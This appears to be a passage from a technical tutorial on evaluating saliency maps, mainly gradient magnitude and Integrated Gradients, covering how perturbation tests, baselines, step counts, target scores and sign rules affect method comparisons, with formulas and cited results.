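This is exact for linear models and a close approximation for any smooth model if the noise is small enough. For any number of perturbed features, the sum is largest when $S$ contains the features with the largest gradient magnitudes. So no map can beat gradient magnitude on this test, whether or not the gradient helps explain why the model gave its answer.

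Replacing a feature with noise is a different perturbation from adding noise to it. If uniform noise between 0 and 1 replaces a pixel, the expected output of a linear model falls by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$, the same amount as if the pixel were set to mid-grey. Integrated Gradients with a mid-grey baseline then ranks the pixels in the best order. Readers therefore can't tell which method had the advantage if they know only that the test used noise.

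Deep networks have no such formula, but the result still depends on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. As replacements, they tried single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and changes to the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed so much that they consider the deletion score unreliable for comparing methods. They kept every method's default settings, so the attribution maps stayed the same and the changes in ranking came from the replacement.

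### Two linear approximations of one model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more general account of the coupling. They treat an attribution method as a way to fit a simple model $g$, here a linear one, to the network $f$ around the input $x_0$. Fitting requires a neighbourhood, meaning a distribution of altered inputs on which $g$ should match $f$, and a loss that measures the mismatch:

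$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\right]$$

For both gradient-based methods, the loss is the squared difference between the derivatives of $f$ and $g$ with respect to $\xi$, but the neighbourhoods differ. The plain gradient uses inputs $x_0 + \xi$, where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise whose spread shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline uses inputs $\xi x_0$, where $\xi$ is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the inputs lie on the straight path from zero to $x_0$. By the chain rule, the derivative of $f(\xi x_0)$ with respect to each feature's multiplier is the feature's value times the partial derivative of $f$ for that feature at $\xi x_0$. The weights of the linear model $g$ that minimise the squared error are the averages of these derivatives, so the fit returns the input times the average gradient, which is the IG formula.

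This framework applies to the signed gradient but not to gradient magnitude. Taking the absolute value of the signed gradient discards the signs of the weights, so $g$ cannot match a model with negative weights.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any model of the simple class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits $f$ in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least $d$. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's loss is largest. The loss at that input must be at least $d$, since no model in the simple class has a smaller worst-case loss.

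This proves that a bad neighbourhood exists, but not that a tester would ever use it. The theorem guarantees nothing for a linear $f$, because $d$ is zero. The rankings can still reverse in a linear model when the features lie at different distances from the baseline, as in the investment example. The theorem therefore covers the part of the coupling due to the model's curvature, and the formula $w_i(x_i - c_i)$ covers the part due to distance.

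Han and colleagues' experiment is closer to what a tester does. They trained small networks on two tabular datasets, one for predicting life expectancy from 20 features of a country and one for predicting loan repayment from 24 features of an application. For 100 test cases, they altered the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked features by setting them to zero or adding Gaussian noise, and recorded the absolute change in the prediction. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, occlusion and LIME did best when features were set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. This held for both datasets, for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked features, and for the different networks.

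On the life-expectancy data, the three-layer network had a test error of $8.23 \times 10^{-5}$, only 16% lower than the $9.80 \times 10^{-5}$ of a linear regression. The network may therefore have learned a nearly linear relationship. If so, most of the reversal would come from multiplying by the feature's value, and little of it from saturation. Image classifiers could behave differently, but the experiment confirms that the reversal in the three-feature example also occurs with trained models and real data.

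### Infidelity makes the dependence explicit

Infidelity, one of the three criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compared on their four-feature model, uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for any distribution of perturbations. Let $I$ be a random perturbation that the tester subtracts from the input, and $\Phi$ a map with one signed number per feature. The map predicts that the output will fall by $\sum_i I_i \Phi_i$, and infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction:

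$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\sum_i I_i\,\Phi_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\right)^2\right]$$

Lower infidelity is better. The distribution of $I$ is part of the definition, so reporting an infidelity requires choosing one. This test needs the signed gradient rather than its magnitude, because for $f = -x$ the magnitude would predict that the output falls when it actually rises.

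In the three-feature example, the gradient is $(4, 1, 0)$. Dividing the IG scores by the distances from the baseline gives $(4, 1, 1.25)$, which can be compared with the gradient. If the perturbation sets one randomly chosen feature to zero, the rescaled IG scores predict the fall in the output exactly for all three features, so their infidelity is 0. The gradient predicts no change for $x_3$, but the output falls by 2.5, so its infidelity is $2.5^2/3 \approx 2.08$. If the perturbation adds small noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every feature, the gradient's infidelity is 0 and that of the rescaled IG scores is $1.25^2\sigma^2 \approx 1.56\sigma^2$.

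Yeh and colleagues derive the best possible map for any perturbation distribution for which the inverse below exists:

$$\Phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[I I^{\top}\right]\right)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[I I^{\top}\, \overline{\nabla f}(x, I)\right]$$

Here $\overline{\nabla f}(x, I)$ is the average gradient on the straight line between $x - I$ and $x$. The best map is therefore a weighted average of many Integrated Gradients (IG) calculations, without the final multiplication, each with its own perturbed input as the baseline. If the perturbations are tiny changes in single features, all the lines shrink to the input and the formula gives the gradient. If the only perturbation is the full step from the input to the baseline, the inverse does not exist, and every map whose scores, multiplied by the step, add up to the change in output is equally good. IG is one of these maps. If the tester sets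 one feature at a time to zero, the best map is occlusion. Zero replacement therefore gives IG an advantage over the gradient, but in a nonlinear model it doesn't always make IG the best map.

Measurements by Yeh and colleagues show how much multiplying by the distance from the baseline matters in a comparison. On handwritten digits (MNIST), when the perturbation moved the image to a noisy version of the baseline, infidelity was 4.12 for the plain gradient and 2.75 for Integrated Gradients (IG) without the multiplication. This perturbation roughly follows the IG path, which gave IG the advantage. They then multiplied both maps by the distance, which turned the gradient into gradient × input, and removed square patches from the images. The gap was smaller on digits (2.38 against 1.88) and almost vanished on CIFAR-10 (15.99 against 16.03) and ImageNet (0.25 against 0.24). The best map for each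 perturbation did far better than either method, with an infidelity of 0.51 in the first test and, in the patch tests, 0.46 on digits, 2.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet.

They also ran a study in which the perturbation matched the question being asked. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a written caption in the other, and they trained one model that relied on the image and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people guessed from a map which half the model had used. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with the map that minimised infidelity with a whole half of the picture as the perturbation. The study was small, but the result supports choosing the perturbation to fit the question.

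Sarpong and Commey sum up the choice as one between fidelity at the input and fidelity averaged over the neighbourhood that the perturbations define.

### Altered inputs that the network has never seen

A perturbation can also distort the result for both methods. A photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the training data. This may cause a perturbation artefact, a change in the network's prediction that occurs because the grey specks look like texture or edges, even if the pixels under them carried no information.

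Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet50 classified 76.68% of the unaltered ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the drop to 0.5% came largely from the unfamiliar look of the inputs.

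Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score built up on inputs that were far out of distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from inputs close to normal images. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, and they argue that it rewards whichever map makes the image recognisable in the fewest steps. In their ResNet50 experiments, the ranking of attribution methods by insertion was much more stable across replacement values than the ranking by deletion. If their argument is right, this stability reflects how the network handles strange images and does not show that the ranking is correct. The insertion ranking was less stable on a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as others had proposed, did not remove the dependence on the replacement value.

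A good replacement must remove the information in part of an image without making the image look strange, and these two aims conflict. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by the drop in logits, and strangeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal activations. None of the 11 common replacements they tried did well on both. Some uniform or noisy images even led the ResNet50 to predict a particular class with confidence, so an image that looks empty to a person can still give the network evidence for a class.

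Generating a realistic fill doesn't solve this. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the map correctly marks the snow, a generative model fills the gap with more snow and the output hardly changes. They propose computing an image for each network that brings the activations before its last layer close to zero. Filling with this image achieved a better compromise between the two aims, but it is still a fixed replacement value, so in a linear model it would favour Integrated Gradients with the same image as the baseline.

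### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

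They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

With retraining, the gradient and Integrated Gradients both did worse than random removal at every level on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, although both had appeared to work without it. Repeating the standard test, which omits retraining, with Integrated Gradients would have seemed to confirm the gradient's result, because the artefacts affected both methods.

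They ranked pixels by the signed gradient and signed IG scores, and also by the squares of those scores. With squared scores, both methods did slightly better than random. Squaring gives the same order as taking the absolute value, so this result is the more relevant one for gradient magnitude. The much-quoted result that gradients are worse than random applies to the signed ranking, which puts strongly negative pixels last.

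*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information (2021)* reports a similar experiment on CIFAR-10. With retraining, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest did not lower accuracy until 70% of them were gone.

These results don't prove that the maps were wrong about the original network, because retraining produces a different network, which can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information, so if a map marks scattered pixels, the new network can read the same content from the pixels around them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, for example when a grey silhouette has the outline of a bird. ROAR measures how much information about the label is found only in the marked pixels, whereas faithfulness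 concerns which pixels one particular network used. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. The full study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

### Reducing the artefacts without retraining

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods (2022)* replaces the retraining with a better fill. Its noisy linear imputation sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. The test that uses this fill without retraining is called ROAD (remove and debias). The researchers checked it by ranking the attribution methods with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that retraining adds little once the fill is unobtrusive,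 but it does not show that either ranking is correct.

A tester can also keep an ordinary perturbation and estimate how large the artefacts could be. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, blurred pixels in a ResNet50's ImageNet images, once in the order of a map and once in reverse. Call the accumulated loss of accuracy $F$ for the most important pixels first and $U$ for the least important first. Each is the sum of a loss from missing information and a loss from artefacts:

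$$F = F_I + F_A, \qquad U = U_I + U_A$$

To separate them, they repeated the test with maps that belonged to other images and shifted those maps by 10 to 100 pixels. A borrowed map holds no information about the image, so the information lost should be about the same in both orders. The difference between the two results, $F^s - U^s$, then estimates $F_A - U_A$. Since $U_A$ cannot exceed $U$, the artefact part of the original result has an upper limit:

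$$F_A \le U + (F^s - U^s)$$

They took $U$ from a squared version of SmoothGrad, which had the smallest value and so gave the tightest limit, and treated a negative difference as zero. With up to 40% of the pixels blurred, and all areas multiplied by 100, the results were:

| Ranking | Total loss $F$ | Largest possible artefact | Loss from missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
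| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| Random control | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

The ranges do not overlap, so artefacts of the estimated size cannot explain why both methods beat the random control, or why Integrated Gradients (IG) beat gradient magnitude. Brocki and Chung summed the absolute values over the colour channels, so neither map depended on the signs that had mattered in ROAR. Their IG baseline was black and their replacement was a blur, so the test did not reuse the baseline. The estimated limit on artefacts assumes that a borrowed map causes artefacts as strong as the image's own map does. This is plausible for a general effect such as added edges, but less so if an artefact depends on where the blur meets the object.

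### A rule for choosing

The tester should use at least one perturbation that favours neither method, or else one that favours each. The linear formulas help to identify which is which:

| Perturbation | Response measured | Best ranking in a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the IG baseline | Fall in output | Integrated Gradients (signed) |
| Add small zero-mean noise | Squared change | Gradient magnitude |
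| Blur, or fill from neighbouring pixels | Fall in output | Neither, unless the IG baseline is the same blurred or filled image |

For images, a blur or a neighbour fill is usually the most practical single choice. In a linear model, replacing a pixel this way changes the output in proportion to the pixel's weight times its difference from its surroundings. Gradient magnitude ignores that difference, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline uses the difference from black instead. The blur has to be strong enough to remove information. Brocki and Chung increased its radius until the classifier's accuracy on fully blurred images fell to zero, and testers can run the same check before computing any saliency maps. Blurring or filling whole patches also removes more information than altering scattered pixels, whose neighbours still show what was there.

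If no such perturbation suits the data, the tester should run both zero replacement and small noise, with both methods and a random control in each. For text, the noise is added to the token embeddings, although the resulting vectors no longer correspond to any word. The most informative results are gradient magnitude under zero replacement and Integrated Gradients under noise, because each method is then tested with the perturbation that favours the other. If both still beat the random control, the coupling between method and perturbation cannot be the reason. In the three-feature example, neither beats the control under these conditions, so "beats random" would not be a safe finding for either map.

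## Fixing the settings that both maps depend on

In the three-feature example, gradient magnitude and Integrated Gradients rank the features differently when the IG baseline is zero. Suppose the tester keeps the same model, input and perturbation but starts the path from $(0, 2, 1)$, perhaps because it is the average training input. The input $(0.5, 3, 2)$ now differs from the baseline by 0.5, 1 and 1, and $x_3$ stays on the flat part of the function along the whole path. The IG scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the two methods agree on the ranking.

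Both maps depend on the target score and on the rules for handling signs and combining several numbers into one score. The IG map also depends on the baseline and the number of steps. A tester should fix all of these before looking at any results.

### The IG baseline

With a black baseline, the black pixels of the X-ray fracture get an IG score of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a similar case in which a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar also gets a score of zero, although a level of 0 would be fatal. Gradient magnitude doesn't use a baseline, so it doesn't have this problem. The tester can therefore list the parts that are close to their baseline values and check whether gradient magnitude ranks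 any of them highly.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction. They suggest a black image, or zero embeddings for text. Checking for an output near zero makes sense for a probability but not for a logit, because a logit of zero doesn't mean that the class is unlikely. A tester who uses logits should instead check that the probabilities at the baseline don't already favour the class in question.

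Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives for images:

| IG baseline | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Simple and widely used | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| The valid image farthest from the input | No pixel is close to its baseline value | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| A blurred copy of the input | Removes detail, as people imagine missing information | Underrates smooth areas, which blurring hardly changes |
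| Random noise | Does not single out one colour | Some pixels match the noise by chance, unless the tester averages over many draws |
| Many training images, with the maps averaged | Uses images like those the model has seen | Needs more samples to converge |

They tested these baselines on 1,000 images by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with the mean or with a blur. The noise and training-image baselines did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels, but this is weak evidence for it because the baseline and the replacement value are again coupled.

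The baseline can even change which method does better. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests Integrated Gradients and Guided IG, a variant that bends the path to avoid steep gradients, on a ResNet18 with 500 ImageNet images. Measured by the difference between the insertion and deletion scores, Guided IG did better with a zero image (0.254 against 0.156) and an average colour (0.332 against 0.272), but worse with a blurred copy (0.288 against 0.304).

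A tester should use at least two IG baselines of different kinds. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that, for another variant of Integrated Gradients, other constant baselines gave nearly the same average results as black. The fidelity scores, including deletion, stayed within 0.7% of their mean on one network and within 4% on another. Noise baselines had larger effects, and the effects differed between the networks. For most image sets, black and grey would therefore be a poor pair, and black and a set of training images would be better. At least one of the two baselines should also differ from the replacement value.

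### Baselines for text

For text, the baseline replaces each token's embedding, usually with a vector of zeros, the embedding of the padding token or the embedding of the mask token. A zero vector works with any model, but it usually isn't the embedding of a real token, so the model has not learned what it means. The padding token fills short texts up to a common length. Models normally ignore padded positions, so they may not have learned what this token means either. The mask token marks a hidden word that the model has to predict.

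Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a reference value can represent absence only if the model was trained on it. By that standard, zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are out-of-distribution. Models trained on masked text have a trained "absent" state, the mask token, but models trained only to predict the next token have none. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to reconstruct texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked. Older masked models such as BERT were trained with only a small share of each text masked, so a baseline made entirely of mask tokens is unusual even for them.

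The argument is about replacing whole tokens, so it applies only partly to Integrated Gradients. Even if the baseline appeared in training, the points on the path between a mask embedding and a word embedding generally do not correspond to any token. Still, the mask embedding is the best first baseline for a model trained with masking, and the zero vector is the second. For a next-token model, the tester can use the zero vector and the padding embedding, after checking that they differ, because some software sets the padding embedding to zero.

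Testers usually keep the special tokens at the start and end of a text unchanged in the baseline. Integrated Gradients then gives these tokens a score of zero, while gradient magnitude may rank them at the top. Excluding them from both rankings avoids a disagreement unrelated to the text.

### The number of steps

The completeness gap shows whether the sum over the steps is close to the exact integral. It is the error in the total score as a share of the change in the target score:

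$$\text{gap} = \frac{\left|\sum_i \text{IG}_i - \big[f(x) - f(x')\big]\right|}{\left|f(x) - f(x')\right|}$$

In the three-feature example with a zero baseline, three steps give $x_3$ the values 0.67, 1.33 and 2. The function is still rising at only the first of these values, so the average derivative for $x_3$ is 0.83 instead of 1.25.

| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total | Gap | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
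| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 11.1% | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 2.40 | 7.40 | 1.3% | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ |
| Exact integral | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 0% | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ |

With a limit of 5%, the first calculation fails and the second passes. The first also ranks the features exactly as gradient × input does. With three steps, the gradient at the input has a third of the weight in the average, so using too few steps can make the IG map look more like the gradient than it should.

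The scores can also add up to the correct total when they are individually wrong. For $f = \min(x_1, 1) - \min(x_2, 1)$ at $(2, 2)$ with a zero baseline, the exact scores are 1 and −1. A single step gives 0 and 0, and both pairs add up to the correct total of zero. To catch such errors, the tester can double the number of steps and see whether the ranking changes. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* describes a similar check on the image classifier AlexNet. It compared maps computed with up to 256 steps against maps computed with 300 and found 128 steps sufficient.

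Integrated Gradients may need more steps on one network than on another. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, varied the number of steps on ten ImageNet classifiers. On InceptionV3, the insertion score rose from 0.129 with 32 steps to 0.135 with 128, and they consider the gains beyond about 32 steps marginal. On ResNet152V2, however, the score rose by 12%, from 0.176 to 0.197.

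### Saturated stretches of the path

Even when an IG map is computed exactly, most of its scores can come from a part of the path where the output hardly changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) on 2,500 ImageNet images, using logits, a zero baseline and 200 steps. For each image, they found the point on the path where the logit had completed 90% of its total change, then computed IG scores separately for the stretches before and after that point. The two sets add up to the full map.

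By completeness, the scores from the second stretch add up to only 10% of the change in the logit. The individual scores can still be large if they have opposite signs. The path moves all the pixels at once, so the output can stay level while the effects of individual pixels cancel out. Here is an invented example with three pixels:

| Stretch | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
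| First | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Second | 5 | −7 | 3 | 1 |
| Full path | 9 | −4 | 5 | 10 |

The output rises by 9 in the first stretch, where B contributes more than C. It rises by only 1 in the second, but C gains enough on B there to rank higher in the full map.

Miglani and colleagues found that the second stretch dominated in all three networks they tested:

| Measurement | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
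|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path needed for 90% of the change | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Size of the second stretch's scores relative to the first's | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity of the full map to the first stretch | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of the full map to the second stretch | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Perturbation score, first stretch only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
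| Perturbation score, full map | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Perturbation score, second stretch only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

The perturbation score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important pixels first. A higher score is better. The first stretch alone did best on every network. The test replaced removed pixels with zero, which was also the IG baseline, so the advantage could be larger or smaller with another replacement value.

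This matters for a comparison with gradient magnitude because the second stretch ends at the input. If the gradients along the second stretch dominate the IG map and resemble the gradient at the input, the map is a less independent check than it appears.

The pattern may not hold for every model. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) measured each part of the path's share of the total absolute score, averaged over 100 images. In their ResNet-50, which had newer weights, Integrated Gradients accumulated most of its scores early, so a tester should plot the target score along the path for the model in question. The calculation already produces these values, so the plot takes little extra computation. If the curve flattens early, the tester can compute a second IG map that stops at the 90% point and repeat the perturbation test with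 it.

### The target score

A poor choice of target score can mislead both methods in the same way, and repeating the test with Integrated Gradients would not reveal it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this can happen with logits. A classifier turns its logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

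$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

Take a model with two classes and the logits $f_1 = 2x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the probability of class 1 is 0.88. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits doesn't change this probability, but it changes both maps of the class 1 logit:

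| Target score | Gradient magnitude | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1, original model | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Logit of class 1, after adding $5x_2$ | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Logit difference $f_1 - f_2$, either model | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

In the altered model, both methods rank $x_2$ first, although $x_2$ has no effect on the probabilities. A perturbation test that records the logit would wrongly support this ranking, because setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the logit by 5. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that perturbation tests record the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit.

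*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in a full-sized network, a VGG19 altered without changing its output probabilities. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits at the last convolutional layer highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities didn't change.

That alteration was deliberate, but an ordinary network could also have a large shared term, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look sensible because the logits also capture what typical images of each class look like. If they are right, a logit map may mark parts that make an image look typical of its class, even if those parts don't help distinguish that class from the others.

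Two target scores avoid the problem. One is the difference between two logits, $f_t - f_r$, where $t$ is the class to explain and $r$ is a rival class. It suits questions such as why the model chose "sheep" over "cow". The other is the log-probability of the class, whose gradient is an average over all the possible rivals, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_j p_j\,\big(\nabla f_t - \nabla f_j\big)$$

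The term for $j = t$ is zero, so the remaining weights sum to $1 - p_t$, and the whole gradient is very small when the model is almost certain. This does not affect the ranking by gradient magnitude at a single input, but it changes the IG map because points on the path where the model is confident count for less. Explaining a probability has a similar effect, and Miglani and colleagues note that it can reduce the influence of a saturated stretch of the path when the probability approaches 1.

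*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods like Integrated Gradients tended to do better with logits than with probabilities, while the results of gradient methods fluctuated between the two. Both methods need the same target score in a comparison, so the tester should compute both maps from the logit, then again from the log-probability or a logit difference. If the rankings differ, the second pair is safer for questions about the model's choice between classes.

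### Signs and aggregation

The tester can rank IG scores by absolute value or by signed value. The absolute ranking suits a test that measures how much the output changes in either direction, and the signed ranking suits one that measures how much it falls.

Murphy and Shrestha show how much this choice can matter. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet images once by absolute score and once with negative scores set to zero. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for five of their eight methods. Blur-IG follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one. Reveal-IG, their own method, averages the output over noisy inputs and gradually reduces the noise.

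| Method | ResNet-50, absolute | ResNet-50, positive | ViT-B/16, absolute | ViT-B/16, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

On ResNet-50, Blur-IG leads in the absolute ranking, but by less than the statistical uncertainty. In the positive ranking, which takes signs into account, Reveal-IG leads and Blur-IG scores little more than a third as much. On ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, Reveal-IG leads in both rankings. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients swap places between the two rankings on both networks. The plain gradient scores below Integrated Gradients in every column, so that result does not depend on the sign rule here.

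Murphy and Shrestha summed each pixel's saliency values over the three colour channels before taking the absolute value. A positive derivative for red can then cancel a negative one for blue. This cannot happen when the tester keeps the largest absolute value across the channels, as Simonyan and colleagues did. Murphy and Shrestha's plain gradient is therefore not quite the usual gradient magnitude.

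For text, the tester has to combine the scores of hundreds of embedding dimensions into one score per token, and a token's IG contributions can cancel. Suppose a token's two-dimensional embedding differs from its baseline by $(1, 1)$ and a linear model has weights $(6, -5)$. The two dimensions contribute 6 and −5, which have a sum of 1 and a norm of $\sqrt{61} \approx 7.8$. Replacing the whole token with its baseline lowers the output by 1, the sum, so the sum is the better summary of IG scores when the test removes whole tokens.

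The norm of the contributions also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we rotate the embedding space by 45 degrees and adjust the weights so that the model gives the same outputs, the token's difference becomes $(\sqrt{2},\ 0)$ and the weights become $(1/\sqrt{2},\ -11/\sqrt{2})$. The contributions become 1 and 0, so their norm drops from 7.8 to 1. Their sum is still 1, and the length of the gradient vector is still 7.8.

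The natural choices are therefore the length of the gradient vector for gradient magnitude and the sum over dimensions for Integrated Gradients. This difference in rules alone can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two tokens in the earlier linear model. To find the cause of a disagreement, the tester can add an intermediate map, like gradient × input in the three-feature example. Here, that map multiplies the gradient at the input by the difference between the input and the IG baseline, then sums over dimensions. It differs from Integrated Gradients only in using the gradient at the input instead of the average gradient along the path.

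## Running the comparison and testing whether the finding changes

After fixing the settings of both maps and before running the test with either method, the tester writes down the finding in one sentence. The wording matters because a second attribution method tests some findings directly and others hardly at all.

### Five kinds of finding

The simplest finding is that a map beats a control, such as a random order. If the gradient map beats the control, repeating the test with Integrated Gradients can't overturn that result, because it concerns only the gradient map. The repetition tests the broader claim that the model relies on a few parts of the input and that a reasonable method can find them. One successful map is enough to support this claim. On FEVER, for example, attention weights barely beat the control, but LIME succeeded. A map can beat a random order by getting only a few parts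 right, though, so success with both methods doesn't show that either map is right in detail.

To check a finding that one attribution method beats another, the tester should change the model, the data or the perturbation, because changing the methods would change the comparison itself. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods, including gradient magnitude and Integrated Gradients, on eight image classifiers. Rankings from convolutional networks such as ResNet50 did not reliably carry over to transformers. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also found very different rankings across models, datasets and test protocols. Rankings were nearly constant across checkpoints of one training run, so a later checkpoint is a poor substitute for a second model.

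Repeating the test with Integrated Gradients is most useful when the finding is that one model or training condition has more faithful maps than another, because that claim is about the models and the attribution method is only used to measure them. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compares six networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one stop after another. Perturbing the stop with the highest gradient score changed the network's choice in 46% to 52% of steps, and one network did best on every deletion measure. Averaged over the six networks, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave rates within 0.02 of each other. These averages do not test the ranking of the networks, which Afifi tabulates only for the gradient. The best network led the next one by 0.03, and Integrated Gradients could reverse that order without changing the average. To check the ranking, a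 tester needs each network's score under each method.

A finding can also be about which inputs matter to the model. Afifi added up the scores by type of information. For the networks with a plain attention encoder, vehicle capacity and customer demand received about 60% of the total under the gradient, whereas delivery time windows received the largest share, over 40%, under Integrated Gradients. The deletion test perturbed whole stops, so it could not show which type mattered more. Running a second method can show that such a finding depends on the method. If the methods agree, the tester still has to alter the inputs they identify and compare the effect with that of altering the same number of other inputs.

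A saliency map can also serve as the standard for judging another explanation, such as attention weights, the passages that human annotators marked or a language model's stated reasons. Repeating the test with a second saliency method shows whether the verdict depends on the first. Even if the two methods agree, the stated reasons may not be faithful, because both maps may miss the same inputs. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but scores a network's internal components instead of its inputs. The scores for a decision and for the model's report on that decision had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with faithful reports and 0.08 in models with unfaithful ones. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36, accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of attribution method.

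### Fixing the examples, target score, k and perturbation

Both methods must run on the same examples, with the same target score, number of removed parts $k$ and perturbation. The tester should choose the examples before seeing any maps and decide whether to include inputs that the model misclassifies. Naming one main comparison also helps, because five values of $k$, two perturbations and two IG baselines give 20 results, and on average one of them will be significant at the 5% level even if the methods don't differ.

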